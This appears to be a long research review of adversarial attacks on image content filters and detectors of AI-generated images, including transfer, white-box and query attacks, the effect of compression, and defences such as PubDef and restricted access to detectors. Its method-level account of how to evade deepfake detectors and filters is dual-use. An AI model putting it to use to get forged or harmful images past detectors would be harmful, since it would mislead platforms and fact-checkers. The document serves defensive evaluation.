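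Adding more edits to the training data brought diminishing returns. Accuracy on the held-out edits jumped when the researchers added certain edits and otherwise stayed mostly flat. The order in which they added the edits exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because they started with those that had helped most on average across the training set. But some edits also duplicate each other. Leaving out the style transfer barely changed accuracy on ColorPatternOverlay because other edits made up for it, while leaving out the shifted lines clearly lowered accuracy. An operator who keeps adding variations of familiar edits may therefore gain little.

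Stimberg and colleagues tried four training methods designed for cases where new data differs from the training data, but none of them did significantly better on the held-out edits than ordinary training. Three of the four used information about which edit each training photo had.

### Larger models without the special training

A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 edits did clearly worse on the held-out edits than several larger models trained on none of the edits. Larger models within each family tended to do better, and the models that classified ordinary ImageNet photos best generally also classified edited ones best.

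These models differ in more than size. Many of the larger ones had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a bigger collection of photos. This pretraining improved accuracy on all 22 edits in one family of models but had mixed results in another. It made little difference to a vision transformer that the researchers trained themselves, which did well on the held-out edits after training only on unedited photos. That model had trained with MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment, while the ResNets in the main experiments had used only cropping and colour changes. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the advantage comes from size, network design or augmentation.

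This still suggests that an operator should replace a small model before spending much effort on collecting edits. An operator can also do both, since the vision transformer improved on two of the three held-out edits after training on the other 19. The benchmark's models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones would score higher if the trend with size has continued.

An operator who can tolerate false alarms can act on the model's second or third guess as well as its first. When Stimberg and colleagues counted an image as correctly classified if the right class was among the model's top five guesses, the best CLIP model's worst-case score rose from 55.5% to 87.6%. But with only 16 classes, five random guesses would include the right one 31% of the time. A filter that blocked a picture whenever any of its top five guesses was a banned category would also block many harmless pictures.

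### Adversarial training against visible edits

The researchers also tried adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, but it lowered accuracy on the held-out edits, probably because it prepares a model for much smaller changes. Training on the visible edits did not protect against tiny calculated changes either, so an operator who expects both kinds of attack cannot rely on training for just one.

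Stimberg and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not help against their edits, but the results in their appendix are more mixed. For networks trained only on unedited photos, adding adversarial training significantly improved accuracy on seven of the 19 training edits, including text, icons and shifted lines. Several of the seven disturb fine detail but leave the object's outline visible, and adversarially trained models rely more on large shapes, which may explain the gain. A different choice of held-out edits could have made adversarial training look useful. The training also used only two attack steps per image, and more thorough training might give different results.

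### Withholding the code

Stimberg and colleagues released the edited photos but withheld the code that makes the edits, to avoid helping people get harmful pictures past filters. Nobody has compared attackers who have the code with attackers who lack it, so the benefit of this secrecy is unknown. It is probably small, because the paper describes all the edits, standard image software can produce similar ones, and the researchers expect attackers to think of more elaborate methods. The researchers also tuned the settings for ImageNet photos of one size, so even an attacker with the code would have to adjust them for other pictures.

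Defenders may lose more than attackers from this decision. An attacker needs only one edit that works and can make it by hand. A platform that wants to train its filter on all 19 edits has to apply them to many of its own images, and without the code it must first write and tune its own version.

The three held-out edits are public, but the benchmark depends on developers not training on them. Someone could include them in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and get a high score that doesn't measure how well the model handles unfamiliar edits. Keeping the three edits private and testing models on request would have prevented this.

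An operator has better reason to hide which edits it trained its filter on. Models in the benchmark classified images far more accurately when they had trained on the edit used, so an attacker with the list would choose an edit that is not on it. Without the list, the attacker might waste several attempts on edits the filter already recognises. This protection would not last long on a platform where people can see whether their posts stay up, because the attacker would learn from each attempt whether that edit works.

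## Detectors of AI-generated images: secrecy and distorted training data in one system

Unlike the filters in Google's benchmark, which had to recognise what a picture showed, a detector of AI-generated images has to work out how the picture was made, usually from faint statistical traces that the generator leaves in the pixels. Compressing or resizing an image can erase these traces, so developers train detectors on compressed and blurred images. Forgers can also hide the traces deliberately, which gives owners a reason to keep their detectors secret. Researchers have tested both defences on one well-known detector. Its training prepared it for ordinary compression and blur but not for tiny deliberate changes, which made it perform worse than chance even when it was kept secret.

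### Training on blurred and compressed images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a ResNet-50 detector on 720,000 images, half of them real photos and half from a single image generator, ProGAN. They then tested it on images from ProGAN and ten generators not used in training. In one version of the training, each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being compressed as a JPEG. In another, both chances were 10%. Every version also used random crops and flips.

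The table gives average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The researchers added no blur or compression to these test images.

| Source of the fakes | Trained without blur or JPEG | Each with 50% probability | Each with 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BigGAN | 72.2% | 88.2% | 84.5% |
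| CycleGAN | 84.0% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| GauGAN | 67.0% | 98.1% | 89.5% |
| StarGAN | 100% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| SAN (enlarges real photos) | 93.6% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 98.2% | 66.3% | 89.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 90.1% | 90.8% | 92.6% |

The average hardly changed, but the scores for individual generators varied a lot. With the 50% setting, six of the ten unseen generators became easier to detect and four became harder. SAN's output differs from a real photo only in fine detail, and training on blurred images probably taught the detector to ignore fine detail. Wang and colleagues could not explain the drop on face swaps. JPEG compression alone gave the best average, 93.0%, while blur alone lowered it to 84.4%.

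Training on distorted images helped more consistently when the test images were also blurred or compressed. A detector trained without these distortions got worse on every generator, and training with both blur and compression was best or nearly best for most of them. Wang and colleagues also collected 1,000 generated and 1,000 real faces from a website that stores its pictures as JPEGs. The detector with the 10% setting classified 83.6% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 74.9% when the researchers first shrank the images, a change that was not part of its training.

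### The same detector with and without its parameters

Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked this detector in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector usually rates the real image as more likely to be fake.

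The attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller network (ResNet-18) on ProGAN images they had collected themselves. This surrogate was a much worse detector than the target, with an AUC of 0.85.

| What happens to the fakes | AUC of Wang and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|
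| Nothing | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Ordinary compression and blur | Above 0.94 |
| Transfer attack | 0.22 |
| White-box attack | 0.0005 |

Secrecy therefore raised the detector's AUC on attacked images by about 0.22, from 0.0005 to 0.22. The comparison is approximate because the transfer test used fakes from one generator and the white-box test used a mixture. The gain has no practical value, because a detector with an AUC of 0.22 is still useless. Keeping more of the design secret might have helped, since the attacker knew which generator had supplied the training fakes.

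Compression and blur lowered the detector's performance by at most about 0.03, while a change too small to see removed almost all of it. Carlini and Farid needed to alter only 1% of the pixels to fool the detector on half of the fakes. The changes were roughly a tenth of the size needed to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier. On average, the changes followed the grid of 8 × 8 blocks that JPEG compression uses, so the researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned some quirk of compression in its training data.

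The researchers did not attack a version of the detector trained without blur and compression. The nearest comparison is their surrogate, which they trained with only crops and flips. Its AUC under white-box attack was 0.003, so there is no sign that the distorted training images helped. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where random changes rarely resembled the most damaging one.

Carlini and Farid reject security through obscurity as a defence. Even so, they withheld their own attack code, to make misuse slightly harder.

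### Attacks on newer detectors

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, found that Wang and colleagues' detector had an AUC of only 0.46 on pictures from four newer text-to-image models. After they retrained it on such pictures, its AUC rose to 0.99. They then attacked it and six other detectors, altering real photos to look fake as well as fakes to look real. A forger would normally alter only the fakes, so the detectors scored lower in these attacks than they would against a forger.

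The table shows the retrained detector's AUC with a budget of 8/255. The last figure is calculated from the percentage drop that Eddoubi and colleagues report.

| What the attacker uses | AUC | Benefit of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | 0.00 | Not applicable |
| One detector of a different design | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| One detector of a similar design | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All six other detectors, simple method | 0.45 | 0.45 |
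| All six other detectors, stronger method | About 0.06 | About 0.06 |

Secrecy seems to give almost perfect protection unless the attacker picks the right surrogate, in which case it gives none. An attacker who cannot tell which of the six surrogates is right can use them all by following the average of their gradients. CWA, a stronger method designed for groups of surrogates, removes most of the remaining benefit of secrecy.

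The attacker had an unusual advantage because the surrogate with the similar design had trained on the same images as the target, as had two of the other five. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore also tried their attacks on five detectors that other teams had trained on different data. With a budget of 16/255, the AUC fell by 0.14 to 0.22 for three of these, and much further for the other two, from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. The researchers published the 216,000 attacked images so that developers can test new detectors without running an attack. This test can reveal an insecure detector, but a detector that passes might still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

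Hiding one component of a detector may not help much either. Some detectors pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and judge the image by how closely the copy matches the original. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that attacks prepared with one autoencoder also worked on detectors that used another.

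Commercial detectors are vulnerable too. Eddoubi and colleagues submitted 50 fakes to two of them, before and after the attack. Sightengine's accuracy on the fakes fell from 66% to zero, and HIVE's fell from 60% to 44%. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of HIVE, on 200 real and generated images. Its AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.766 with an attack budget of 8/255. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real images, it caught 99% of the fakes before the attack and 30% after. HIVE confirmed the results. Its detector held up better than the open detectors in the same study, but as with other commercial services, outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy was the reason.

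### Reposting compared with deliberate attack

Ordinary compression defeats many detectors. Most of those tested in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) failed quickly after slight JPEG compression, mistaking generated images for real ones. *TextRich* (2026), which uses images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, reports that compression also did the most damage to the best detector it compared. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out that many standard tests use images straight from the generator, so developers can easily miss the problem.

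According to the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), detectors that look for faint noise patterns remain very vulnerable to compression even after training on compressed images, and resizing the training images sometimes makes a detector worse.

Mavali and colleagues measured the effects of reposting and deliberate attack, first separately and then together. They tested four detectors, all trained on images with common distortions. To imitate a typical social media post, the researchers shrank each image to 75% of its size and compressed it. For heavy damage, they halved its size, compressed it more and added blur and noise. The table shows the average AUC, with an attack budget of 8/255. In the last two rows, the attacker used the other three detectors as surrogates.

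| Attack | Image not reposted | Typical reposting | Heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Transfer attack | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Transfer attack prepared with random resizing | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |

Typical reposting alone lowered the AUC by 0.07, while either attack alone lowered it to about zero. Reposting also damages the attacker's changes, which is why the scores in the second row rise from left to right. But if the attacker randomly resizes the image at each step of the attack, typical reposting hardly helps the detector. The researchers simulated the reposting because platforms' terms of service limit this kind of testing. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) offers more realistic images, which had passed through services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Instagram two to six times, but it includes no attacks.

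Compressing the attacked images weakens the attack much more for some detectors than for others. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests with a budget of 16/255, the attack reduced the AUC of Wang and colleagues' retrained detector by 73.5% without compression and by 72.8% with it. For a detector built on CLIP, compression reduced the drop in AUC from 86.5% to 45.2%.

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) shows the same contrast in a detector trained with blurred and compressed images. The detector's average precision stayed at about 98% after JPEG compression or a simulated screenshot, but an attack aimed at the features it uses cut the share of fakes it caught by about 30%.

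### Training on attacked images

Mavali and colleagues also tried a defence based on adversarial training. One of their detectors, UnivFD, passes each image through CLIP and then through a simple final layer, the only part that is trained. They replaced CLIP with RobustCLIP, a version that had already gone through adversarial training, and retrained the final layer.

Training on distorted images raised the detector's AUC under the strongest transfer attack from 0.001 to 0.722, but lowered its AUC on unaltered images from 0.914 to 0.844. Secrecy had added at most 0.001 to the original detector's AUC, because it scored only 0.001 against an attacker without its parameters. When the attacked images then went through typical reposting, the AUC was 0.772 with the distorted training data and 0.060 without it.

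The gain of 0.72 may be too high. The four detectors in the main experiments were all unhardened, and Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks on hardened models work better when the surrogate is also hardened. An attacker who suspected this defence could build a surrogate on RobustCLIP too.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, found that the benefit of training on attacked images can disappear when a detector is tested on unfamiliar images. They trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one collection of videos, FaceForensics++, then retrained them with attacked images as 20% of the data. They made these images using three attacks on all five types of detector. The table shows how often transfer attacks, made using a different type of detector from the one attacked, succeeded with a budget of 9/255.

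| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Celeb-DF, a different collection | 55.8% | 57.0% |

The attack success rates include the detectors' ordinary mistakes. The detectors were already less reliable on Celeb-DF, so some of these images would have fooled them without any attack. On unaltered Celeb-DF images, the training raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.829, which shows that the detectors became better at recognising unfamiliar fakes, although they did not become better at resisting attacks on those fakes.

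The 6.2% figure also favours the defence, because Serrano and colleagues prepared the test attacks on the original detectors, as they had the training attacks, and did not recalculate them for the retrained ones. When they left the strongest attack, PGD, out of the training, it succeeded 39.5% of the time on FaceForensics++, compared with 89.8% before any retraining. Secrecy helped much less. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time on the ordinary detectors when it used the target's own parameters, so hiding both the parameters and the type of detector stopped only about 10% of attacks.

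### Who should be able to use a detector

Journalists and fact-checkers need detectors, but anyone who can use one can also test forgeries on it. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) discussed this problem with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, machine-learning research and human rights work. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, they distinguish five levels of access to detectors.

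| Access to the detector | What a forger can do |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the trained model | Test forgeries privately and train a generator to beat it |
| Anyone can submit images | Submit variations until one passes |
| The design is public but the parameters are not | Train a similar detector, given enough data and skill |
| Only approved users can submit images | Test forgeries through a stolen or leaked account |
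| One organisation uses it privately | Test nothing, and perhaps not know that it exists |

The case for restricting access to a detector is that each test gives a forger another chance to get a fake past it. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger needs an average of 1,000 variations of a fake to beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate. This assumes that every variation has the same independent chance of passing, which is unlikely when they all come from one image. Carlini and Farid give a more realistic example, in which a forger needs a portrait for a fake profile and can use any face. The forger would have to try about ten different portraits to get one past a detector that catches 90% of fakes.

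A platform also gives information away when it acts on a detector's verdict. If it removes a fake at once, the forger learns that the detector caught it. A delayed response reveals less, and only counting fakes reveals nothing. Leibowicz and colleagues add that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity. They expect restrictions to work mainly against people who depend on tools made by others, because an intelligence agency could steal a detector or build its own.

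One argument against restricting detectors is that newsrooms need them to check suspicious videos, and human rights groups need them to answer claims that genuine evidence of abuse is fake. Organisations in poorer countries could be left with little access. Secrecy would also slow research and keep the latest advances from most defenders.

A private detector's flaws may also go unnoticed. In Facebook's deepfake detection contest, the entry that ranked first on Facebook's own test videos got about 83% of them right, but only about 57% of videos from real users. The best entry on the users' videos got about 65% right, and guessing would get 50%. None of those videos had been made to evade detection. The organisers found this weakness because they tested the entries on outside data, which the owner of a private detector might never do. Carlini and Farid warn that a false sense of security can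 be worse than having no detector, because a fake that passes gains credibility.

Leibowicz and colleagues propose arrangements between these extremes. A few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly. Journalists and civil society groups would get weaker ones through a monitored service that limits queries. Non-profit hubs would vet these users and send suspicious videos that could do serious harm to a stronger detector. Specialist organisations could also examine media for newsrooms that lack the skills. Because users would receive answers rather than the model, the provider could cut off anyone who misused the service. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, a spy uses a reporter's stolen password to test a forgery, and Google notices the extra traffic and locks the account.

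Limiting queries addresses only part of the threat, though. Mavali and colleagues' query attack, using up to 500 queries, lowered the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.738. Their transfer attacks sent the target no queries and lowered the average AUC to almost zero. Restricting one detector therefore gives little protection while similar ones are public, and persuading most researchers to withhold theirs would harm research in the ways Leibowicz and colleagues describe.

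They also suggest relying less on detectors. Makers of image and video generators could build hidden signatures into the output, and app stores could require this. Checking for a known signature is much easier than looking for unknown traces, but it would not catch forgers who build their own generators.

HIVE already limits access to its detector. It keeps its parameters secret but lets people submit images through a free web page, and its rate limit allowed Mavali and colleagues only 200 images. A forger trying to get a single picture past the detector may need far fewer submissions.

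## PubDef: training a model whose weights stay secret

Forgers can evade a secret detector of AI-generated images by preparing attacks on similar public detectors, and ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable in the same way. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the owner keep a model's parameters, or weights, secret and train the model to resist transfer attacks, which are prepared on other models, in this case ones that anyone can download. On ImageNet, a PubDef model classified 63.0% of images correctly under the most effective of 264 transfer attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered images was only 1.8 percentage points below an ordinary model's. But an attacker who has the weights can make it misclassify every image.

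### An attacker who can only download models

PubDef is meant to stop an attacker who can download every public model trained for the same task and run any published attack on those models. The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a model, perhaps because no suitable training data is public or training would cost more than the attack is worth. The attacker can submit altered images to the target, but cannot make the long series of queries that a query attack needs. Sitawarin and colleagues think this fits tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a failed attempt can expose the attacker.

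The researchers chose this attacker by asking which attacks remain after an owner has taken simpler precautions. Keeping the parameters secret rules out white-box attacks. Returning only labels, limiting queries and watching for repeated submissions all make query attacks harder. None of these precautions stops an attack prepared on a public model, which may need only one submission. In their conference slides, the researchers compare the combination of defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others.

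In a summary of *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), PubDef's developers concede that an attacker who relies on public models is weaker than the usual transfer attacker, who can train a surrogate. They expect attacks from public models to be the most common in practice because they require the fewest resources.

### Training on attacks prepared in advance

An attacker of this kind has a limited number of options, each combining one public model with one attack algorithm. The owner can therefore train on a list of attacks. If xᵢ is the image x after attack i, and y is its true class, PubDef lowers the average of

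L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y)

The first term is the model's error on the unaltered image. The second is its error on the attacked versions, where the weights πᵢ add up to 1 and set how much each attack counts. The simplest version picks one attack at random at each training step.

PubDef's attacked images depend only on the public models, so the owner can prepare them all before training starts. In adversarial training, they depend on the model being trained. This puts PubDef between data augmentation and adversarial training, because its alterations are the worst ones for models likely to make mistakes similar to the new model's, but do not target the new model's weaknesses directly.

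Preparing the attacks in advance saves time. Let T be the time that adversarial training takes to go through the training images once. Preparing attacks on four public models, with four versions of each image, takes 16T. Each pass through the images then takes 0.2T, so 50 passes take

16T + 50 × 0.2T = 26T

compared with 50T for adversarial training. A second model can reuse the same attacks and takes only 10T. Preparing one version of each image instead of four lowered accuracy under attack by half a point or less.

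These times are for the version that picks attacks at random. It did well on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under attack on ImageNet was only 58.6%. The 63.0% came from a version that gives more weight to attacks that currently cause larger errors, and that version probably takes longer to train.

Sitawarin and colleagues also considered switching at random between models. They trained four, each against PGD attacks from a different public model. Each resisted the attacks it had trained on much better than the other attacks. If the owner picks among the models and the attacker picks among the attacks, each with the best possible probabilities, the expected accuracy is 73.0%. A single model trained on all four kinds of attack got at least 90.4% against each one, so combining the defences in one model worked better here than switching between them.

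### One public model from each group

Training against every public model would be slow, so the researchers looked for a small selection that represents the rest. They found that the way a public model was trained matters most, and they sorted the models into four groups:

- ordinary models
- models with adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel value
- models with adversarial training that limits the overall size of the change instead
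- models trained to cope with natural damage to images, such as noise and blur

The owner starts with any ordinary model and the most resistant model from each of the last three groups. After training, the owner tests the new model against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group produces much stronger attacks than the chosen one, it replaces the chosen one. CIFAR-10 needed no replacements, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each. Those two datasets had only three groups, because RobustBench offered no models for them that were trained with a limit on the overall size of the change.

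The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when the researchers left out one group.

| Groups used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Without ordinary models | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Without adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Without adversarial training, overall limit | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Without models trained on natural damage | 94.9% | 56.9% |

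In each case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Training against one group can partly protect against another. Training only against a model with an overall limit gave more than 80% accuracy against attacks from models with a per-pixel limit, but the reverse gave little protection.

Using two or three models per group, or all 24, raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. The choice of model within each group matters more than the number of models. Accuracy under attack averaged 77.3% when the researchers picked one model from each group at random, and 62.9% when they ignored the groups.

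One model per group is probably enough because attacks from the same group resemble each other. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of attacks on the same image, which is about 0 for unrelated attacks. The average cosine was 0.23 and 0.24 within the two groups of adversarially trained models. For three CIFAR-10 photos, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among each of these groups' attacks. That is few compared with the photo's 3,072 colour values, but each group had only 44 attacks (11 algorithms on each of four models), which could vary in at most 44 directions. Among ordinary models the average cosine was only 0.04, so similarity does not explain why one ordinary model can represent the other 11.

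### Results against 264 attacks

The researchers used 11 algorithms to prepare attacks on 24 public models, 12 ordinary and 12 hardened. They scored each defence by the attack that damaged it most. They compared PubDef with the most resistant adversarially trained model of the same architecture on RobustBench.

| Model | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, best attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, best attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, best attack |
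|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef had trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, all using PGD. Its accuracy against those was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 70.6% on ImageNet, so unfamiliar attacks lowered its accuracy by 1.7 and 7.6 points. The best attack on the ImageNet model came from a public ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as that model. PubDef also beat two earlier defences that combine several networks with different weaknesses. With adversarial training added, those defences reached 59.6% and 66.7% on CIFAR-10.

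The zeros in the first row are surprisingly low. Fenaux and colleagues used the same ImageNet budget of 4/255, and their best transfer attack left ordinary models with about 29% accuracy on average. PubDef's attacker could choose from many more surrogates, and one of them may have been nearly identical to the undefended model. An owner who deploys a downloaded model without changing it has no secret parameters.

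The comparison with adversarial training may also overstate PubDef's advantage on two datasets. For ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 comes from a 2020 paper, and the attacker's list of surrogates includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from that same paper. CIFAR-100 has a similar overlap. If the attacker could use the target itself as a surrogate, the ResNet-50's 36.2% accuracy is a white-box result. Sitawarin and colleagues define the attack to exclude this but do not say how they handled these models. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not have this problem, and PubDef leads there by 19.8 points.

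### Without secrecy

PubDef's accuracy falls to 0% under a white-box PGD attack with enough steps, so its training gains nothing when the parameters are public. Hiding an ordinary model's parameters also gained nothing on ImageNet, but combining PubDef's training with hidden parameters gained 63 points.

Demontis and colleagues' formula shows that adversarial training can weaken every attack by shrinking the model's gradient. PubDef probably points the gradient in a different direction from the public models' gradients without shrinking it much. An attack computed on a public model then pushes the image in a fairly harmless direction, but one computed on PubDef itself still works. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warned that a model can look robust in transfer tests merely because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's. PubDef creates this difference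 on purpose, so a good transfer result is evidence of protection only while the weights stay secret.

An attacker who can query a model does not need its parameters. Sitawarin and colleagues tried the Square attack, which makes random changes to an input and uses the model's scores to see which help. They also tested an existing defence that adds fresh random noise to every input. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with noise whose standard deviation is 0.02 of the brightness range.

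| Model | Noise added | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary training | Yes | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training | No | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | No | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | Yes | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, 1,000 queries reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, and on CIFAR-100 to 0.3%, slightly below the undefended model. With noise it reached 79.8%, but most of that came from the noise itself, which raised the ordinary model to 66.2%. The noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy by 7.2 points, removing most of its advantage over adversarial training. With half as much noise, PubDef kept 92.6% clean accuracy but scored 75.6% after 1,000 queries, slightly less than the adversarially trained model's 76.5%. An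 owner who needs protection against queries therefore cannot also have the 96.1% clean accuracy in the main results. Lucas and colleagues also showed that persistent attackers tend to defeat random noise.

Returning only labels gives limited protection. After 1,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 models without noise, one label-only attack needed an average change of about 12/255 per pixel value to fool PubDef, compared with about 7/255 for the ordinary model and 39/255 for the adversarially trained one.

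### Stronger transfer attacks

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested PubDef's ImageNet model against 23 transfer attacks and basic PGD. They prepared the attacks on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. PubDef misclassified between 47.0% and 99.3% of the images, depending on the attack. An adversarially trained model misclassified between 21.7% and 26.0%, except under an attack from a hardened surrogate, which raised its error rate to 62.0%. This model misclassified about 22% of the images without any attack, so most of the attacks had almost no effect on it.

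These results are consistent with the original ones, because PubDef was trained against changes only a quarter as large, while the adversarially trained model was trained against changes of 8/255. They show how quickly the protection can disappear when an attacker makes larger changes than expected. An undefended vision transformer did better than PubDef under all but one of the attacks, probably because it is less similar to a ResNet-50.

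The most successful attack trains a network to generate the changes, which PubDef's assumed attacker cannot do. But FIA, an attack that needs no training and disturbs the features most important to the surrogate's answer, still succeeded 92.6% of the time. An attack from a surrogate with an overall limit on changes succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% from one with a per-pixel limit. The ImageNet version of PubDef had not trained against the first kind, but that may not explain the difference, since the same attack was also the stronger of the two against three of the four undefended networks.

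An attacker can also use many public models at once. Sitawarin and colleagues tried combinations of four on CIFAR-10. The strongest combination left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy, making it a weaker attack than the best single surrogate. Larger combinations may be more dangerous. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight ImageNet models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. One standard method had an average success rate of 72.6% with four surrogates and 93.2% with 20. When it used a different four of the 20 at each step, the rate was 88.4%, with no more computation than a fixed set of four.

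The eight targets did not include PubDef, but two had been trained in an older, similar way, on attacks prepared on other, fixed models. Against one of these two, the attack's success rate rose from 69.1% with four surrogates to 95.2% with 20. An attacker could use 20 surrogates without training any models, so the attack stays within the limits that Sitawarin and colleagues set, except for its larger budget.

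Such attacks may be less reliable against unfamiliar targets. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) tested attacks that combine surrogates, using 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with hardened targets. Existing methods did not carry over well to the harder settings, and refining them with queries helped little or not at all. This supports Sitawarin and colleagues' view that a strong transfer attack is difficult to carry out, though it does not test PubDef's resistance to one.

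### Whether owners need a robust model at all

Sitawarin and colleagues think most research assumes too strong an attacker. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) agree in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, and argue that most companies don't need hardened models. They consider white-box attacks impractical in most businesses, because someone who can steal a model's parameters usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, a criminal who has broken into a hospital's computers could change a patient's diagnosis in the records instead of altering the scan.

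Their case rests on the cost of lost accuracy. Suppose a share p of all inputs are attacks, an ordinary model has accuracy A and always fails under attack, and a hardened model loses z in accuracy but resists attacks perfectly. If every mistake costs the same, hardening pays off only when

z < A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening a model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 points. Raff and colleagues add that a hardened model also takes more resources to train. If an attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, as in bank fraud, hardening can be worthwhile despite a larger loss of accuracy.

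No real model resists attacks perfectly, but the same reasoning works with Sitawarin and colleagues' ImageNet results. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 17.4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 36.2, so it breaks even when

17.4 × (1 − p) = 36.2 × p

which gives a p of about 32%. PubDef loses 1.8 points and gains 63.0, so it breaks even at about 3%. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, PubDef breaks even at about 0.3%. Raff and colleagues' objection is therefore much stronger against adversarial training than against PubDef, provided the attacker is as limited as Sitawarin and colleagues assume.

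Raff and colleagues would rather reduce p by changing the system around the model. A company can require a credit card or security key to use the model, add rules written by people, or retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate how common attacks are. In one of their examples, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues think in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have protected the office better than a more robust model.

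Ding and colleagues found that models retrained on the same data tend to keep the same weaknesses, so retraining does not reliably stop old attacks from working. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks, companies that supply models to others, and models that run on users' devices. PubDef would not protect those on-device models, because attackers can extract their parameters.

The remaining dispute is about attackers who train their own surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined and well-funded attacker could collect data, have paid workers or the target model label it, and then prepare attacks that might get past PubDef. This can happen outside the laboratory. In one of Raff and colleagues' own cases, outsiders built a copy of the security company Proofpoint's spam filter from information the filter added to emails, then used the copy to evade the original.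 Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because other parts of the company's system still worked.

Training a surrogate can also take little data. Biggio and colleagues needed only 100 PDF files, and Demontis and colleagues needed 1,180 images, though both tasks were easy. PubDef's assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because a task with many public models often has public training data too, such as CIFAR-10, which anyone can download and use to train a model.

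An attack from an ordinary surrogate model would probably fail against PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a few of their 24 "public" models themselves, including one for CIFAR-10, and PubDef resisted attacks from those too. An attacker who followed the published method to train their own PubDef model would be a harder test. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks work better when the surrogate and the target are trained in the same way, so this copy might share many of the original's weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test this attack, and a model's owner should try it before adopting PubDef.
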